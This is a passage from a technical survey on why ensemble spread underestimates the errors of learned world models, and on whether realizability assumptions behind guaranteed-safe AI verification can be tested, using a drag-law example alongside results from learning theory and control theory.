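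The spread's rank correlation with error was +0.90 at 100 steps, but errors grow as a forecast gets longer, so a step count would also rank them to some extent. Singh found that the spread ranked errors better than a step count at every horizon from eight steps onwards. On 70 shorter segments, the spread also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement, by 0.28 in Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. So the ensemble provides information about errors that these two signals, which are available without an ensemble, do not.

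However, the spread was far too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. Part of this gap arises because the released code averages the five predictions after each step and gives every member that average as its next input. The spread at step 100 therefore measures only how much the members disagree about the last step, given a shared history.

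Suppose two models predict speeds that differ by one centimetre per step. If each model continues from its own predictions, their predicted positions are a metre apart after 100 steps. The positions are never more than a centimetre apart if both models restart from the average position after every step.

When Singh let each ensemble member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce a 16-fold gap to a twofold one. The trained networks stayed the same, so the improvement comes entirely from how the spread was computed.

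The spread was already too small after a single step, before any error could accumulate. Singh measured this with the ratio of the actual mean squared error to that implied by the spread. Perfect sampling with five members would give a ratio of at most 1.5.

| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Squared-error ratio at one step | Coverage at 100 steps, members continuing separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, five members with shared layers | 20 | 174 | 33% |
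| Retrained, five members with shared layers | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Retrained, five members with shared layers | 20 | not measured | 42% |
| Five members trained independently | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Three members trained independently | 20 | not measured | 48% |

In the ensembles with shared layers, the five members share 89% of their parameters. They can therefore disagree only in how they interpret the same internal representation, and any error in that representation is common to all of them. This is a sampling problem, because the members are mostly copies of one model.

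Independently trained members came much closer to the target. Even an ensemble of five perfect draws would cover only 54% to 59% of errors within one standard deviation, depending on the formula for the standard deviation, and an ensemble of three would cover 45% to 52%. The small size of the independent ensembles could explain their remaining shortfall from 68% at this horizon. But the one-step ratio of 2.6 (interval 1.6 to 2.9) is still above the ideal, though it is based on only four trajectories.

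Singh does not attribute all of the improvement to independence, because the independent ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh matched the parameter counts, the comparison could not distinguish the gain from zero. Singh also points out that spread across members cannot estimate one-step error caused by a model's inability to represent the robot's dynamics. The data do not show how much of the error has this cause.

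The code has one more fault, which concerns the noise that each member predicts. The released training loss compares the recorded outcome $y$ with a random draw from the member's bell curve, so its expected value is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

For any mean $\mu$, this loss is smallest when $\sigma=0$, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero whatever the real noise is. At one step, the released model predicted noise about 1,800 times smaller than its error. RWM-U's reward penalty doesn't use the predicted noise, but MOPO's uses the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, so it would almost vanish with this loss.

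All these results come from one robot, one gait and one dataset. Nobody recorded which data the released model trained on, so the test trajectories may include some of it. Singh's own models trained on 0.13% of the data the original method uses. Singh did not train a policy, so the study does not show how much harm the undersized penalty does.

### Rescaling the spread

A spread that ranks errors well but is too small can't always be corrected by multiplying it by the same constant at every horizon. Singh calculated the factor that would bring 68% of the released model's errors within one standard deviation, and it rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

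Singh therefore used a separate factor for each horizon, fitting the factors on nine of the recordings and testing them on the tenth. For the released model, the share of errors within one standard deviation then differed from 68% by at most ten percentage points at every horizon. But at 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, short of the 95% target. Large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, and rescaling cannot correct this because it does not change the distribution's shape.

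Singh tested 180 combinations of a factor, a horizon and a test set of recordings that the model had never seen. The factor restored calibration in 72 of them. When Singh pooled the test sets, coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, but it was too high on some individual test sets and too low on others.

Rescaling the spread to match measured errors resembles conformal calibration, which has a guarantee when the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. Because it uses measured errors, rescaling can work whether the original problem was misspecification, poor sampling or the shared average, so its success is not evidence of which one caused the shortfall. The errors must be measured in situations like those in which the robot will operate.

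### Models that predict a compressed code

Berger and colleagues studied the recurrent state-space model, a common design for predicting compressed camera images, on four simulated control tasks. They trained five separate predictors of the next compressed image and used their disagreement as the spread. They then had the main model predict 50 steps ahead and compared the predicted robot with the one in the simulator under the same actions.

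When the compressed model started from unfamiliar states, its predictions drifted towards codes that were common in the training data. The five predictors agreed about such codes, so the spread fell even as the predicted robot state moved further from the real one. Where the familiar codes were associated with high reward, the model also overestimated the reward. In contrast, an ensemble that directly predicted joint angles and speeds became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its spread was high.

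The spread at each step depends on the code the model has just generated. It measures how uncertain the next prediction is given that code, not whether the robot would have reached the state the code represents. In the robot study, letting ensemble members continue separately reduced a similar problem, but it might help less here because the members could all drift towards the same familiar codes.

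Berger and colleagues describe their pictures of the drift as observations, not definitive findings. They also picked the unfamiliar starting states by looking for high disagreement, so their experiment can show that disagreement falls during the drift, but it would miss any unfamiliar state where the predictors agreed from the start.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how well ensemble disagreement tracks error away from the training data. The ensemble had five predictors for a simulated two-legged runner, which used different random seeds but shared the same frozen image network. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678, with a 95% interval from 0.635 to 0.719. When the actions were random, which took the runner away from the training data, the correlation was 0.027, with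 an interval from −0.029 to 0.080. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and the correlation weakened when either one was unfamiliar.

Disagreement therefore failed even to rank cases by error in the situations where people would most like a warning. The correlation can also be lower because errors vary less from case to case, so the correlation alone does not show that the errors were larger than the spread. The measurements cover five-step forecasts and do not test calibration.

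In another experiment, Vakalis found an error that all five predictors shared. Vakalis gave the simulated robot short pulses of action and compared their actual effect on its running speed with the effect in each predictor's forecasts. On the score used, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no effect. Estimates read from real outcomes scored about 0.39, but those read from the forecasts scored between −0.005 and 0.064 because all five predictors greatly underestimated the effect. Since the predictors shared this error, their disagreement would not necessarily reveal it. The cause could be the frozen image network, the training method or the limited range of the data, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

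To improve the ranking, Vakalis added a penalty for distance from the training data, weighted equally with disagreement. This raised the rank correlation for these five predictors by 0.024 but lowered it for two other families of models, from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Disagreement alone remained informative for both families, so the drop to 0.027 does not happen in every model.

### Average error and error on one input

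Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* that ensembles are much better at estimating how wrong a model usually is than how wrong it is about a particular input. They trained about 46,000 neural operators on problems with exactly known solutions. Neural operators are networks that take a function as input and return another function, such as the solution of a physical equation.

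In one experiment, Yen and colleagues trained networks to turn a polynomial $u$ into $\tfrac12u'+2u^2$. They generated 50 training sets of 250 polynomials each and trained 15 networks with different starting weights on each set. They then asked how well the 15 networks from one training set could estimate the 80th percentile of error across all 750 networks.

Most estimates of this kind were within 10% for the error averaged over all test polynomials when the networks had enough output points to learn from. Estimates for individual polynomials were less reliable. The table shows how often they were off by more than 10% or 30% for four network designs with 125 output points.

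| Network design | Off by more than 10% | Off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% of polynomials | 16% |
| DeepONet with polynomial basis | 65% | 15% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% | 0.3% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |

This experiment does not compare spread with error directly. Yen and colleagues calculated each network's error from the exact solution, which a user would not have. Even with that advantage, the errors of 15 networks trained on one dataset often gave a wrong estimate of how large the error on a particular polynomial would be after training on other datasets. All 15 networks learned from the same 250 examples, so they shared the gaps in those examples.

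This is a sampling failure because the ensemble varied only the starting weights. Resampling the data for each member, as Chua and colleagues did, adds some of the missing variation, but every resampled dataset still comes from the same recordings.

In a second experiment with a two-dimensional physical equation, the estimates for individual inputs were usually better, particularly on coarse grids. The most accurate networks had such small errors that misjudging the 80% level would rarely matter in practice. Neither experiment predicted a system step by step, so the study does not show how such misjudgements accumulate over a forecast.

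### How to separate the causes

An undersized spread in a neural network ensemble is not enough to show misspecification. On the same robot and recordings, Singh's independently trained members had a much smaller one-step gap between spread and error than members with shared layers. Much of the gap therefore depended on how the ensemble was built.

A more direct test would create a copy of the problem in which realizability holds. Researchers would train one network on the robot's recordings, freeze it, and use it to generate a new next state for every recorded state and action, adding noise similar to that in the real data. The frozen network would then be the true dynamics for the generated data, and it would belong to the hypothesis class by construction. Researchers would train a new ensemble on this data, with the same design and training procedure as the original, and compare its spread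 with its error.

Suppose that on the real robot, the error is eight times the spread. If it is also eight times the spread on the copy, poor sampling and training are enough to explain the result. If the factor on the copy is only 1.5, the real robot probably does something that the model class can't represent, such as reacting to a variable that nobody recorded. Varner's two versions of the clotting model allow a similar comparison, since the class contains the truth in one version but not in the other.

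The weakness of this test is that ordinary training also produced the frozen network. New members may therefore learn it more easily than other functions in the class, which would make the sampling look better than it is. Researchers could repeat the test with frozen networks that fit the recordings equally well but behave differently elsewhere. They could get these from Osband and colleagues' random prior networks or from QUAM's search for disagreeing models.

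Another test applies to a region where the ensemble agreed but was wrong. Researchers would collect new data there, train a model of the same design on both the old and new data, and check it on further points from the region. If this model is accurate there and fits the old data as well as the original members did, the model class contained a good model that the ensemble missed.

In the drag example, the class $av+bv^2$ would pass this test with new measurements around speed 3, but the straight line $cv$ could fit them only if it fit the low speeds less well. The line's failure would show that no line in the class fits all the data, because least squares finds the best one. A neural network could also fail because training did not find a good model that the class contains.

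## What a verifier can and cannot check about the assumption

In control theory, model invalidation means showing that no model in a given set fits the data. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, base their account on Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a scientific theory but never establish it. They call a model unfalsified by a dataset if some setting of its parameters, together with some sequence of disturbances that the model allows, reproduces every measurement exactly. They avoid the word "validated" because new data may still refute the model.

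The same asymmetry applies to realizability. If no model in the class fits the data, the true dynamics are not in the class, but finding a model that fits does not prove that they are.

### Refuting the straight line

In the drag example, where the true law is $v^2$, the mean squared residual of the fitted line is about 0.0225, more than twice the noise variance of 0.01. The sum of the squared residuals over all 300 measurements, divided by the noise variance, is about 674. If the true law were a line, this value would average 299, with a standard deviation of about 24. The result is 15 standard deviations above that average, which rules out every line, because least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

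This rejection is statistical, since normally distributed noise could in principle produce any set of measurements. It becomes a proof if the engineer knows a strict limit on the measurement error. Suppose the recorded values lie exactly on the curve $v^2$, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.1. If the true law were a line, it would have to pass within 0.1 of every recorded value. But every line differs from $v^2$ by more than 0.1 somewhere between $v=0$ and $v=1$, so the true law cannot be a line if the measurements cover that range.

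Nobody can check every parameter setting of a nonlinear system with many parameters. *Probabilistic and Set-based Model Invalidation and Estimation using LMIs* (Streif, Henrion and Findeisen, 2019) describes a method for systems governed by polynomial differential equations. The method encloses the set of parameters that agree with the data in a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set is empty, no parameters agree with the data, which proves that the model is invalid. If the larger set is not empty, the model may still be invalid. The method never rejects a correct model as long as the stated limits on the measurement errors are correct.

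The realizability assumption is hard to refute for large neural networks, because a failed training run does not prove that no weights fit the data, and a network that can fit almost any dataset will rarely fail. But a class that no data could refute would be useless for bounding errors. The width at an untested state is small only if the class excludes most of the functions that fit the data, and excluding functions makes a class refutable.

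### When the noise level is unknown

The test above used the known noise variance. If the engineer has to estimate the variance from the same fit, the estimate includes the misfit caused by the curvature. The residuals then have the expected size by construction, so the test cannot detect the misfit.

Hühnerbein and colleagues study a deliberate version of this. Their "optimistic" method looks for the smallest set of disturbances that would explain the data. If the recorded drags lie on the curve $v^2$, it returns a line with $c\approx0.83$ and disturbances of up to 0.17 in either direction. The data do not falsify this model, but at $v=3$ it predicts a drag between 2.31 and 2.66, while the true drag is 9.

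They prove that adding data can never shrink this disturbance set. This improves on the posterior for $c$, which keeps narrowing around a wrong value. Their more cautious "pessimistic" method looks for a set that contains every sequence of disturbances the data and the model permit. It helps when disturbances can enter in several places, such as the vehicle's motion and its speed sensor, because a mismatch can then have many explanations. It adds nothing in the drag example, where only one disturbance explains each measurement for a given $c$. Both methods infer the disturbances from the recorded speeds, so neither shows how large the mismatch becomes at higher speeds.

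The pattern of the residuals can still show that the line is wrong. The residuals are mostly negative below $v=0.75$ and mostly positive above it, while independent noise would change sign at random. Streif and colleagues mention correlation analysis of residuals as the usual way to validate a model in system identification. The engineer sorts the measurements by speed, multiplies each residual by the next one, averages the products and divides by the mean squared residual. The result is about 0.56, whereas independent noise would give a value close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The test therefore rejects the line decisively, without using the noise level.

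But the engineer has to sort by the right variable. If the 300 runs took place in random order and the engineer sorts them by time of day, the pattern disappears. A robot has dozens of state variables, and a misfit may show up only when the runs are sorted by some combination of them.

The effects of unrecorded variables are harder still to detect. Suppose a walking robot has no sensor for wet floors. Its model's errors may look like noise when plotted against any recorded variable. But a floor stays wet for a while, so successive errors will resemble each other, and a test on the residuals in time order can detect this. If the hidden variable instead changed at random at every step, no ordering would reveal it. A model that treats its effect as noise could then be correct, as long as the hidden variable keeps varying in the same way.

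Small misfits can also go undetected. Suppose the true drag is $0.6v+0.2v^2$. The best line is again $0.75v$, but the curvature now adds only 0.0005 to the mean squared residual. With 300 measurements, a test on the size of the residuals that falsely rejects a true line 5% of the time would miss this curve about 85% of the time. Yet at $v=3$ the drag is 3.6 and the line predicts 2.25, an error of 45 posterior standard deviations. An engineer who suspects curvature can add a $v^2$ term and test whether its coefficient differs from zero, which would detect the curve about 97% of the time. So a verifier who has some idea of how a class is wrong has a better chance of refuting it.

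### Two worlds that the data cannot separate

Some failures of realizability cannot be detected from the data. Suppose that in a "straight world" the drag is $0.75v$ at every speed, while in a "bent world" it is $0.75v$ up to $v=1$ and $0.75v^2$ beyond. The class of lines contains the true law of the straight world but not that of the bent world, so realizability holds only in the straight world. Measurements at speeds from 0 to 1 have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so no test based on them can determine whether realizability holds.

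A test of realizability that uses only these measurements must therefore accept the line equally often in both worlds. If it accepts the line 95% of the time when the line is true, it also accepts it 95% of the time in the bent world. Taking more measurements in the same range does not change this.

The argument also limits any error bound. At $v=3$ the drag is 2.25 in the straight world and 6.75 in the bent one. A prediction of 4.5 is off by 2.25 in both, and every other prediction is off by more than that in one of them. So any bound that is valid in both worlds must allow an error of at least 2.25, whatever the prediction. If the engineer predicts 2.25, as the line does, the bound must allow 4.5. In general, if the laws $f$ and $g$ would produce the same data, any bound $u$ that is valid under both satisfies

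$$u(x)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\|f(x)-g(x)\|.$$

Even if the bound only has to hold with probability 95% in each world, it must still be at least 2.25 for at least 90% of the datasets.

The table compares the laws discussed so far. The fitted line is close to $0.75v$ in each case. The test compares the size of the residuals with the known noise level and rejects a true line 5% of the time.

| True drag | Mean squared residual up to $v=1$ | Chance that the test rejects the line | Error of the line at $v=3$ |
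|---|---|---|---|
| $v^2$ | 0.0225 | nearly 100% | 6.75 |
| $0.6v+0.2v^2$ | 0.0105 | 15% | 1.35 |
| $0.75v$, then $0.75v^2$ above $v=1$ | 0.0100 | 5% | 4.50 |
| $0.75v$ | 0.0100 | 5% | 0 |

The bent world has a larger error at $v=3$ than the slightly curved law, yet the test is less likely to flag it. Passing the test therefore does not bound the error outside the tested range.

One new measurement at $v=3$ with noise of 0.1 would separate the two worlds by 45 standard deviations, but a third world could still differ from both at $v=2$. Each experiment rules out only the worlds that don't match the measurements at the speeds it tests, so an engineer needs a further assumption to fill the gaps between those speeds. Assuming a limit on how steeply the drag can rise would be enough, although estimating that limit from data below $v=1$ runs into the same problem.

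The engineer could also fit a device that keeps the vehicle within the tested speeds, below $v=1$, where the difference between the straight and the bent world doesn't matter. Within that range, the engineer can measure the error on fresh data without assuming anything about the class. If a fraction $q$ of states have an error above some tolerance, $n$ independent random tests all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ tests without such an error, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that $q$ is at most about $3/n$.

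Certifying the one-in-a-million error rate in the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues would take about three million error-free tests. The tests must come from the states the system will visit, so a new policy that favours different states would require new tests.

### What learning theory can certify

Computer scientists have studied several ways to check an assumption, or its consequences, before trusting a learned model. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, start from algorithms that learn quickly only if the inputs follow some convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution. They pair the learner with a tester that examines the data. If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester must probably accept. And whatever the inputs look like, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts while the learner returns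 a model whose error exceeds

$$\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest error of any model in the class. Researchers call this testable learning.

The tester only has to check properties of the data that are enough for the learner's guarantee to hold, because confirming the assumption itself is often impossible. No finite sample can confirm that inputs are close to normally distributed in total variation distance. For $n$ binary inputs, checking that they are close to uniform in the same distance takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, or about $10^{15}$ for a hundred inputs. For classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks that averages of the inputs and of their products are close to the values a normal distribution would give, and they prove that this is enough for the guarantee.

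Such a shortcut does not always exist. For another class, convex regions of normally distributed inputs, a known algorithm learns in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ time, ignoring constants and logarithms, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in $n$.

All these guarantees allow for a class that contains no correct model, and they compare the learned model only with the best one in the class. The tested assumption is about which inputs occur, while realizability is about what happens at each input. We can still learn something about realizability on average from the result. If a learner certifies an error of at most $\mathrm{opt}+0.01$ and fresh data show that its model is wrong 10% of the time, then every model in the class is wrong at least 9% of the time, so none is perfect. If the returned model belongs to the class and is wrong 1% of the time,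 the class comes within 1% of the truth on that distribution. Neither conclusion applies to states that the distribution omits.

Dughmi and Pour (2026) note in *Relatively Smart* that this kind of testing becomes trivial when realizability holds and the tester has labelled data, meaning inputs whose correct outputs are known. For example, the tester can set aside some labelled examples and count the model's mistakes on them.

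Their own work concerns certificates computed from unlabelled inputs. They require that a certificate never understate the learner's expected error under any permitted input distribution. In one of their examples there are $n$ possible inputs, and each model in the class gives the same label to all but at most $\sqrt n$ of them. If inputs are uniformly distributed over a million possibilities, a learner that always predicts the most common label in its data has an expected error of at most about 0.2% after a single labelled example. But the error would be much larger if the exceptional inputs came up often. To rule that out, the certifier has to check that the inputs are close to uniform, which takes on the order of $\sqrt n$ samples, here about a thousand, even though the learner is already accurate after one.

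Ensemble spread is also calculated without labels at the state in question. A verifier who knows which states a policy will visit, but not what happens there, has only unlabelled data about them. Dughmi and Pour's example assumes realizability, and certification is still sometimes impossible with the available samples.

They name distribution shift, where inputs after deployment differ from the training data, as a notable exception to the remark about triviality. Klivans and colleagues extended testable learning to this case. The learner has labelled examples only from the old distribution, so it cannot count its mistakes on the new one, and realizability matters again. Suppose the class contains a model $g$ that is right on both distributions. If all the models that fit the old examples nearly agree on the new inputs, the learner's model nearly agrees with $g$ there, so it is nearly always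 right. This applies the unanimity argument for the jamming arm to averages.

If $g$ is wrong on a fraction $\lambda$ of the new inputs, the same argument gives

$$\text{new error}\ \le\ \text{disagreement with } g \text{ on the new inputs}+\lambda .$$

A tester can use unlabelled inputs to estimate how far the surviving models disagree, but needs labels from the new distribution to estimate $\lambda$. In the bent world, the surviving lines agree closely at $v=3$, and all of the error comes from $\lambda$.

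#### Checking someone else's model

A verifier may have far less data than the company that trained a model. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed PAC verification for such cases. In the form that Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe, a verifier sees labelled examples at random inputs, while an untrusted learner, the prover, can look up the correct label of any input it chooses. The two exchange messages. At the end, the verifier either rejects or holds a model whose error is, with high probability, at most

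$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$$

for some factor $\alpha\ge1$. This must hold even if the prover cheats and has unlimited computing power.

The reduction in examples can be large. For functions that depend on only $k$ of $n$ binary inputs, with uniformly distributed inputs, Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ examples, however large $n$ is. But again the certificate compares the model only with the best model in its class, which may itself be poor.

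A safety proof needs the model's actual error, and a verifier can estimate that without a prover. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random labelled examples are enough to estimate one fixed model's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the class. The prover is useful for showing that no other model in the class would have been much better. That helps someone who wants to know whether a company trained its model well, or whether a new class is needed.

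#### Testing only the events that matter

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, ask for less than a match between two whole distributions. They fix a family $\mathcal D$ of yes-or-no questions about an outcome, which they call distinguishers, and measure the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the question on which they differ most:

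$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal D}\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big|.$$

The tester receives samples from $P$ and a description of $Q$. With high probability, it must accept if the two are identical and reject if the distance exceeds $\epsilon$. On the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family. Restricting the questions avoids the exponential number of samples needed to compare full distributions. However, some of the general methods that Bun and colleagues propose still take too long to run.

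This could suit world models. A verifier could take recorded transitions, make a second set by replacing each recorded next state with the model's prediction, and test whether any question in the safety specification distinguishes the two sets. Such a question might be whether the arm came within ten centimetres of a person, or whether the motor overheated. Bun and colleagues also consider a version in which both distributions are known only through samples, as they are here.

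Passing such a test would be evidence about the model's actual error on the chosen events, not just its error relative to the best model in the class, and would not require realizability. However, the test needs many samples when $\epsilon$ is small. With $d=10$ and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 100,000 samples for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $10^{13}$ for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The test also covers only the mix of situations in the recorded transitions, which an optimized policy may change.

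### What the guaranteed-safety proposal offers instead

In the forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a reader objected that a proof relative to a world model is a problem if nobody knows what happens when the real world deviates from the model. The reader preferred guarantees like those of learning theory, which hold for any data distribution that stays the same between training and use.

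Skalse, a co-author of the paper, replied that the assumption of an unchanging distribution is itself a very simple world model. This is fair, because the PAC guarantee also fails if the distribution changes. He added that a guarantee can be useful even if the model isn't accurate in every respect, citing cryptography and aircraft controllers. He also suggested monitoring the environment while the system runs and switching to a safe mode when observations contradict the model.

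In another comment, Skalse uses chess to show how a verifier could deal with a learned model. One network plays chess, and another learns the rules. Statistical tests put an upper bound on the fraction of positions and moves for which the second network gets the rules wrong. The verifier then proves, relative to the learned rules, that the playing network cannot lose within some number of moves. Skalse argues that rules are much easier to learn than good play, so a situation may be out of distribution for the playing network but in distribution for the rules network. He would use such a model only in situations that are, in some sense, within the range of its training data.

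The chess example has the same problem as all guarantees about averages. After three million random tests without an error, the rules network could still be wrong in one case out of a million, and a proof about every possible line of play relies on it being right in every case. Skalse grants that the chess player might target these errors. The guarantee would still be stronger than the alternative he compares it with, which is letting people play against the system and hoping they find its weaknesses.

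*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, emphasizes the choice of model more. It argues that the model need not be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation of the true dynamics, meaning that everything it implies about the system is true, even if it leaves much open. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. For the vehicle, the claim "the drag at speed 3 is at most 10" is true under every law in the table above. If the engine can push with a force of 10, this claim is enough to prove that the vehicle can hold speed 3.

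Soundness in this sense is the credal-set version of realizability, since the truth must lie in the set of possibilities the model allows. This is a weaker assumption than assuming an exact drag law. Skalse illustrates the difference with a building chosen at random from anywhere on Earth. Any particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but one can be nearly certain that the building has a door and a roof.

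The assumption is easier to believe for a wide set, but evidence bears on it in the same way. Apart from noise, one measured drag of 11 at speed 3 would refute the limit of 10, while measurements below speed 1 would not settle whether the limit holds, however many there were.

The drag limit and the mechanical stop on a robot arm are both sound and useful if they hold, so one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was too sweeping in dismissing the idea that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. It is harder to say where the limit of 10 comes from. The post's answer is that people should be able to audit the model. An engineer who knows from fluid mechanics how drag grows with speed can reject a straight line even if it fits every measurement. Such an audit can separate the straight world from the bent one because it uses knowledge from outside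 the dataset. People can't audit a neural network this way if nobody can interpret its weights.

#### Monitoring the model in use

The same commenter called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but argued that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This overlooks that the proof guarantees safety only if the model is sound. The monitor checks for evidence that the model is unsound.

How much protection that gives depends on how the model fails. Suppose the vehicle speeds up gradually in the bent world, and a monitor compares each measured drag with the line $0.75v$. If the monitor raises an alarm at a difference of 0.4 (four standard deviations of the noise), it will probably do so by a speed of about 1.4, long before the vehicle reaches 3. But at 50 measurements per second, noise alone would also set it off about every five minutes. Raising the limit to six standard deviations would reduce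 false alarms to about one every four months, and the monitor would still react at a speed of about 1.5.

The jamming arm gives no such warning. If it jams at any load between 20 and 22 kg and the model does not predict this, the jam is the first sign of the error. A monitor is therefore useful when errors grow gradually and the system can still recover after the alarm, but it cannot prevent a collision that is itself the first deviation.

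The post describes a design in which an advanced controller operates the system and a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for at least the next two time steps, the system stays in states from which the simpler controller can bring it back to safety. The model then has to be accurate about the near future and the recovery, but not about everything the advanced controller might do for hours.

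This replaces one long extrapolation with many short ones. Between speeds 1 and 1.1, the straight and bent worlds differ by at most 0.08, and the vehicle can measure its drag again before going faster. But the design works only if the drag doesn't jump between measurements and the recovery works in both worlds. The post also describes a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that approximates the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error bound. The post suggests that a monitor could detect deviations from the approximation and hand over to a backup controller.

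### Checking the assumption or measuring the error

Checking realizability may be pointless, because engineers cannot confirm the assumption without observing outcomes, and if they can observe outcomes, they can measure the model's error directly.

When people correct an ensemble with held-out data, they measure its error and so generally no longer need the assumption. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, choosing two constants by their performance on held-out labelled examples. One constant adjusts how confident each member is, and the other scales the disagreement between members.

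Stretching the spread in the same way would help the drag model only where there are measurements. Between $v=0$ and $v=1$, the line's root-mean-square error is about 19 times its posterior standard deviation. Multiplying the spread by 19 at all speeds gives 0.58 at $v=3$, where the error is 6.75, about twelve times larger. Heiss and colleagues point out that how fast uncertainty should grow away from the data depends on the model's assumptions, and that confident extrapolation may be justified if the true function is known to be linear in the relevant sense. The held-out examples cannot provide that knowledge.

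A verifier can, however, refute the assumption with measurements taken far from the prediction in question. When the true drag is $v^2$, measurements below $v=1$ are enough to show that no line is correct. The engineer then learns that the prediction at $v=3$ is unjustified without driving at that speed. Measuring the error directly at low speeds would not give that warning, because the errors there are no larger than 0.25 and might look harmless. A verifier should therefore test the assumption this way, even though passing the tests proves little.

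Evidence for the assumption can also come from other systems. Suppose an engineer has tested a class of drag laws at all relevant speeds on 99 vehicles, and it held for every one. If the next vehicle is exchangeable with those, the probability that it alone among the hundred breaks the pattern is at most 1%. This supports realizability at speeds where nobody has tested the new vehicle, but the engineer had to measure errors at high speed on the other 99. Lowering that bound to one in a million in the same way would take about a million vehicles, and the argument fails if the new vehicle differs from the others in some way that affects drag.

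## Bounds that replace realizability with another assumption

Assumptions other than realizability can also lead to an error bound. For example, an engineer may know how steeply drag can rise, or may be willing to assume only that future runs resemble past ones. Some of these assumptions are easier to check.

### A limit on the slope

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs:

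$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

One exact measurement then limits the function everywhere. If the drag is 1 at $v=1$, it must lie between $1-2L$ and $1+2L$ at $v=3$.

The true law must still belong to a class, the functions whose slope never exceeds $L$. But this class includes lines, parabolas and many other curves, and an engineer can specify it with one number that has a physical meaning.

The difficulty is choosing $L$. When the true drag is $v^2$, the steepest slope at the measured speeds is 2. Setting $L=2$ puts the drag at $v=3$ between −3 and 5, which misses the true value of 9. The steepest slope between speeds 0 and 3 is 6, so $L=6$ is valid on this range, but the interval widens to between −11 and 13. If the engineer also knows that drag never falls as speed rises, the lower end moves up to 1. The resulting bound is valid but loose, since a prediction of 7 could still be off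 by as much as 6.

Slope limits are far more useful between measurements than beyond them. With 300 exact measurements spread evenly from 0 to 1, every speed in that range lies within about 1/600 of a measured one, so $L=6$ determines the drag to within 0.01. The number of measurements needed for this precision grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten values for each of ten state variables has ten billion points, which would take more than six years to record at 50 points per second.

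Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, derive the bound for noisy recordings. If $y_j$ is the recorded outcome at state $s_j$, then for every state $s$

$$\max_j\big(y_j-L\|s-s_j\|\big)-\varepsilon\ \le\ f(s)\ \le\ \min_j\big(y_j+L\|s-s_j\|\big)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for the largest possible noise in the system and in the measurements. Every measurement gives an interval and the truth must lie in all of them, so more data can only tighten the bound.

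When $L$ is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slope between any two recorded points, after subtracting the most that noise could have contributed. This estimate never exceeds the true constant. They conclude that, with enough data, it is close to the true constant with high probability, but the theorem they use supports a weaker claim. With about 300 randomly drawn pairs of points, the theorem gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs from the same source are steeper than the estimate. It does not limit how much steeper those pairs are or apply to pairs from elsewhere. In the engineer's case, no pair of speeds below $v=1$ has a slope above 2, so drawing more of these pairs cannot raise the estimate above 2.

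Measurements can therefore refute a slope limit but cannot confirm it, as with realizability. The advantage is that evidence for $L$ can come from outside the dataset. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulations as possible sources. So an engineer can audit a slope limit, which is hardly possible for a trained network's confidence set. But some systems have no finite slope limit. For example, if an arm stops abruptly at a certain load, its speed as a function of load has a jump there.

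### A limit on a function norm

Gaussian processes offer a bound that is a multiple of a computed standard deviation, which looks more like what people want from an ensemble. They use a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the function values at two inputs are related. From the kernel and $t$ measurements, the engineer calculates a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ for every input.

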